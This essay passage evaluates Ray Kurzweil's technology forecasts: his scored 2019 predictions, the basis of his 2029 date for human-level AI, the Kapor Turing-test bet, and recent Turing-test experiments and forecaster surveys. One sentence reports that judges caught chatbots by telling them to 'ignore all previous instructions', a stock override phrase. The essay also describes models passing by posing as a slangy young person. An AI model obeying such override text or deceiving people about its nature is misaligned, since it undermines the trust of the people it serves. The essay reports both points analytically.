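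His hardware and medical predictions for the same year failed much more completely. He expected chips built from carbon nanotubes to be common, but manufacturers still used silicon. He also predicted that life expectancy would have passed one hundred. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the American figure as 78.9 years and notes that it had been falling.

Even so, the two best-scoring predictions for 2019 didn't require a forecast of machine intelligence. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the judges gave an average of 1.3 to the prediction that a human underclass would still be a concern, and 1.4 to the prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. The second was perceptive for 1999. So the suggestion holds only in a limited form. Kurzweil was less wrong about software than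 about virtual reality or medicine, and what he got right about speech tended to come true about ten years late.

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say that he generally predicts the right developments but dates them a decade too early. To test this, Armstrong proposed scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039. The scores will probably rise whether or not the defenders are right, because most of the predictions will stay true once they come true. The defenders also concede that his dates are wrong, and the dates are what people quote him for.

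### Better than whom?

These percentages don't show by themselves whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster, because nobody knows what score a sensible person would have got. Armstrong argued that even 30 percent true is much better than chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions that a coin flip would get right half the time. Kurzweil's prediction that "most conflicts are between nations and smaller bands of terrorists", for example, could have been wrong in many ways, and he published it two years before the attacks of September 2001.

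That reply shows that a score under 50 percent need not be worse than guessing, but chance is a very low standard. One of Armstrong's readers objected that anybody who knows the Earth will stay in orbit can beat random predictions. Another warned that a forecaster can raise his average by making safe predictions or by repeating one prediction in many forms, since a correct prediction of faster chips counts once for laptops and again for supercomputers. The instruction to ignore triviality meant that Kurzweil could get full marks for such predictions.

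Kurzweil's predictions should be compared with what other informed people expected in 1999. One reader, who was in high school when the book came out, remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right and offered to look for the copy. Others pointed out that these notes would have been an imperfect test, because agreeing with a good prediction is easier than thinking of it.

In 2022 a software engineer graded predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to learn which methods of prediction work. For Kurzweil, the engineer used Wikipedia's list of his predictions, as it stood when Diamandis cited it in support of the 86 percent figure. The engineer found 7 percent of them accurate, compared with 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for the business futurist Patrick Dixon. Kurzweil's score is far below the 42 percent found by Armstrong's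 volunteers, presumably in large part because of the choice of predictions, since an encyclopedia is more likely to record bold ones than safe ones. The grades are also one person's judgment, but they place Kurzweil within the range of his peers.

The engineer blamed Kurzweil's method, which is to assume that exponential growth will continue in almost everything and to overstate the evidence until it fits. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually. The forecasters who did well in the comparison knew one field in detail and learned from their mistakes. They included Gates and his colleagues in Microsoft's early leadership, whom the engineer credited with a remarkably accurate picture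 of which technologies would matter, although their dates were too vague to score, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

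## Is the 2029 forecast on course?

With three years to go, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks plausible, which few AI researchers would have said ten years ago. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though it still makes mistakes that most people wouldn't. But there is no record of a machine attempting the strict Turing test that Kurzweil helped design to settle the question. He has also begun to use a second definition of success, and a machine could meet one definition without meeting the other.

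### Where the date comes from

Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Penguin's jacket copy for *The Singularity is Nearer* leaves the year unclear by naming both the 1999 and 2005 books as where "he first predicted" it. In the book itself, Kurzweil writes that he made the prediction in 1999 and repeated it in 2005. He also made a bet in April 2002 that runs to the end of 2029, so the date must be older than the 2005 book.

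O'Keefe's 2007 Fortune profile gave the forecast year as 2027. That was probably a slip or a loose remark, since Kurzweil had by then committed to 2029 in a book and a bet. In 2005 he wrote that computers would pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

He explained his reasoning in an essay for the bet, which appears with his opponent's in Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002). He began with hardware. He estimated how much computing the brain does by multiplying its neurons by the connections each one has, and then by the number of signals each connection handles per second:

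100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 20 million billion operations per second

He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that figure before 2020, based on the law of accelerating returns. He thought software was the harder problem, and he proposed to solve it by copying the brain. Researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he believed the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. He wrote that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the brain's wiring from close up. People would understand how the brain works "well within thirty years", which from 2002 means before 2032. They would then build a machine on the same principles and educate it.

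Kurzweil chose 2029 from near the end of a range rather than calculating it exactly. His hardware argument implies a date before 2020, and his software argument implies one before 2032. His 2045 date for the Singularity comes from a further calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs from how much computing the world will buy and a guess at how much would be needed to transform society.

Kurzweil was early and right about the hardware. By his figures in the Penguin book, a machine that anyone could rent from Google in 2023 performed 26 billion billion operations per second, about 1,300 times his estimate for the brain. The operations are not strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that a lack of computing power was not the only thing holding AI back.

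The software did not come from brain scanning, and no scanners travel through people's capillaries. The brain contributed little to the language models behind today's AI beyond the loose idea of a network of simple units that learns from examples. But Kurzweil correctly expected machines to learn for themselves instead of following rules written by experts. He also expected them to read all of human literature and millions of websites, which is close to how companies train language models. He thought a machine would master basic language through its brainlike design before it started reading, but the models acquired language by reading.

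If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right partly for the wrong reasons. Growth in computing power has contributed much of what he expected to AI, but advances in brain scanning have contributed very little. This matters for the later dates he predicted, because connecting people's brains to computers still depends on the kind of technology that AI turned out not to need.

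### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor accepted that computers could master tasks that depend on remembering facts, and he could imagine one getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy. He thought impersonating a person would be far harder, because people learn mainly through their bodies, senses and feelings, and most of what they learn that way is never written down. He argued that a machine that had read an entire library would still lack that knowledge, so a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about the experience of being human.

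Kurzweil agreed that emotion was the hardest part and called it "the cutting edge of human intelligence". But he thought that emotion was something the brain does, and that a machine built on the brain's principles could do it too. He also argued that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test, so passing one would prove that the machine had fully human-level intelligence.

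The two men agreed on rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the three people, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. All the candidates may invent their life stories. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

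- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test stricter, since a machine can fool two judges and still fail if they find it the least convincing of the four. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail some trials by chance, because one of the four must be ranked last. A full session has at least three trials, and the rules leave open how many the computer must pass. The committee would have to decide, and its decision could determine who wins the bet.

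Neither man has won yet. Kurzweil can call for an early test session if he raises the money, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. He has been careful about claiming victory. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news in 2014 for passing a much easier test, he tried the chatbot himself, posted the transcript and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims, and even in his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he had expected no clear moment of success. *Passing the Turing Test*, an essay from that book, opens with an invented news story in which scientists announce a pass and a famous critic of AI admits he was wrong. Kurzweil then writes that the real event will "almost certainly not" be reported like that.

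### How machines have done so far

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence that machines can pass some form of the test. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, 73 percent of the time and LLaMa-3.1, from Meta, 56 percent of the time when the models were instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent. The judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they could usually recognise a poor imitation.

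Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with fifteen minutes, still much less than two hours. Judges chose the newer GPT-5 over the real person 59 percent of the time, so they did no better than chance at identifying the person. The researchers note that tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, remain to be done.

A Finnish experiment comes closer to the length of the Kapor interviews. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They predicted that it would fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. It passed, with 17 judges right in their final verdicts, 16 wrong and three undecided.

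The games were less thorough than their length suggests, because each participant had to ask and answer questions at the same time, and a typical judge asked only five. The sample is also too small to rule out that judges can do appreciably better than chance. Even if judges were really right nearly two times in three, a result like this one would not be very surprising.

| | Kapor bet | San Diego tests | Finnish test |
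|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both at once | 30 to 100 minutes, typically five questions |
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Students and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university database |
| People competing with the machine | Three | One | One |
| To pass | Fool two judges and rank level with two people | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

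The choice of judges could matter as much as the length of the test. In the San Diego tests, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the candidate to ignore all previous instructions, a common way of trying to make a chatbot misbehave, but few judges tried these methods. A committee that included Kapor would presumably look for judges who know such methods, and would give those judges two hours to use them.

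Some of Kapor's argument has held up badly. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies in San Diego. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because models are trained on text full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their faces. People have evidently written far more about their inner lives than Kapor supposed. But Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge may still be able to catch a machine by asking about an experience the judge knows well, and two hours is enough time to find one.

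The results are also awkward for Kurzweil, who thought tricks would not be enough. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Tricks can't fully explain the results, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But a model that passes with a slangy persona and fails without one has not shown the human-level intelligence Kurzweil had in mind. He could fairly reply that this is why he and Kapor wrote stricter rules.

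In 1999 Kurzweil expected widespread reports by 2019 of computers passing the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions, and expected machines to pass it routinely by 2029. Credible reports became common only with the language models of the mid-2020s, about five years late. With a similar delay, machines would pass the rigorous test in the mid-2030s, unless progress has sped up since.

### The second definition

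Kurzweil's more recent definition is matching the experts in every field at once, which he treats as the same milestone as passing the Turing test. In the Penguin book he writes that a machine able to pass the test will be far better than the best people in most fields, and will have to hide this because a candidate that instantly solves any mathematical problem is obviously not human.

A model can pass a Turing test without being an expert in every field, as GPT-4.5 did with short tests. A later model might have that expertise and still be bad at pretending to be a person, especially if its makers had trained it to say that it is an AI. Kurzweil would then lose his bet with Kapor in the same year that his forecast came true by the newer definition.

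The newer definition is, on the whole, harder to meet, since no human is an expert in everything and it covers skills that a text conversation can't test, such as reading an X-ray. But it has no judges and no pass mark. If Kurzweil marks his own predictions as generously as he did for 2009, he could declare success on whichever definition AI has met by 2029, or allow himself a few extra years.

### AI in December 2026

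In some fields AI already does work that only the best experts could attempt. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are too hard for computers to solve even approximately (described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with AI. In software, AI agents often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and sometimes much larger ones. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

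The same generation of models that can do research mathematics can fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. The five best got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

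The visual mistakes hardly matter for the Kapor bet, because the judges and candidates only exchange text. Inconsistency could matter a great deal, since a judge with two hours can ask the same question in three different ways and compare the answers. Both problems are serious for the newer definition, because an expert radiologist, for example, has to read images correctly for every patient.

Forecasters have tended to favour Kurzweil in the bet. In 2025, participants in Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave an 85 percent chance that a machine would pass under the Kapor rules in time. On a related question about any long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges, their median date was May 2029. That leaves a much narrower margin than 85 percent suggests, because an eight-month delay would miss the deadline.

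### Compared with other forecasters

Experts' forecasts have moved closer to Kurzweil's 2029 date but are still later. Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported a 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Grace and colleagues asked researchers again in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a date of 2047. That was 14 years earlier than the previous forecast but 18 years later than Kurzweil's. Some of the gap comes from the question, since "every task" includes physical work, which his forecast doesn't clearly cover.

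Forecasts on Metaculus moved faster. Kurzweil recalls in the Penguin book that the forecasts for human-level AI were in the 2040s and 2050s while he was writing early drafts. In May 2022 they matched his date of 2029 exactly, and they later went as early as 2026, which he jokes put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

Recent experience suggests the later dates were too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 percent on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and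 it reached 94 percent by September. These short-range forecasts of revenue and test scores can't confirm a date in 2029, but they weaken the case for trusting the groups who thought Kurzweil's date was absurdly early.

People who follow the field closely still disagree about how long the rest will take. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. That nearly matches Kurzweil's newer definition and is at most a year after his date. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. The researcher Ege Erdil was much more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month. He gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert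 before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Both of Erdil's estimates are for harder milestones than Kurzweil's, but they still allow a substantial chance that AI won't reach Kurzweil's by the end of 2029.

The economist John Quiggin is more sceptical than either. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on 19 October, less than two weeks after the Unique Games proof, because he thought it already answered current claims about AI and economic growth. He directs readers to its discussion of Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, which is how much more of something people buy when its price falls. Elasticity matters to Kurzweil's wider vision because computing could become almost free without transforming the economy, but it has less bearing on whether a machine can do an expert's work.

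Kurzweil hasn't moved his date, which was thirty years away when he first published it and is now three. In September 2026 he was still predicting human-level AI around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report. Quiggin's subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", uses an old joke about forecasts whose dates keep getting pushed back, so it doesn't fit Kurzweil's.
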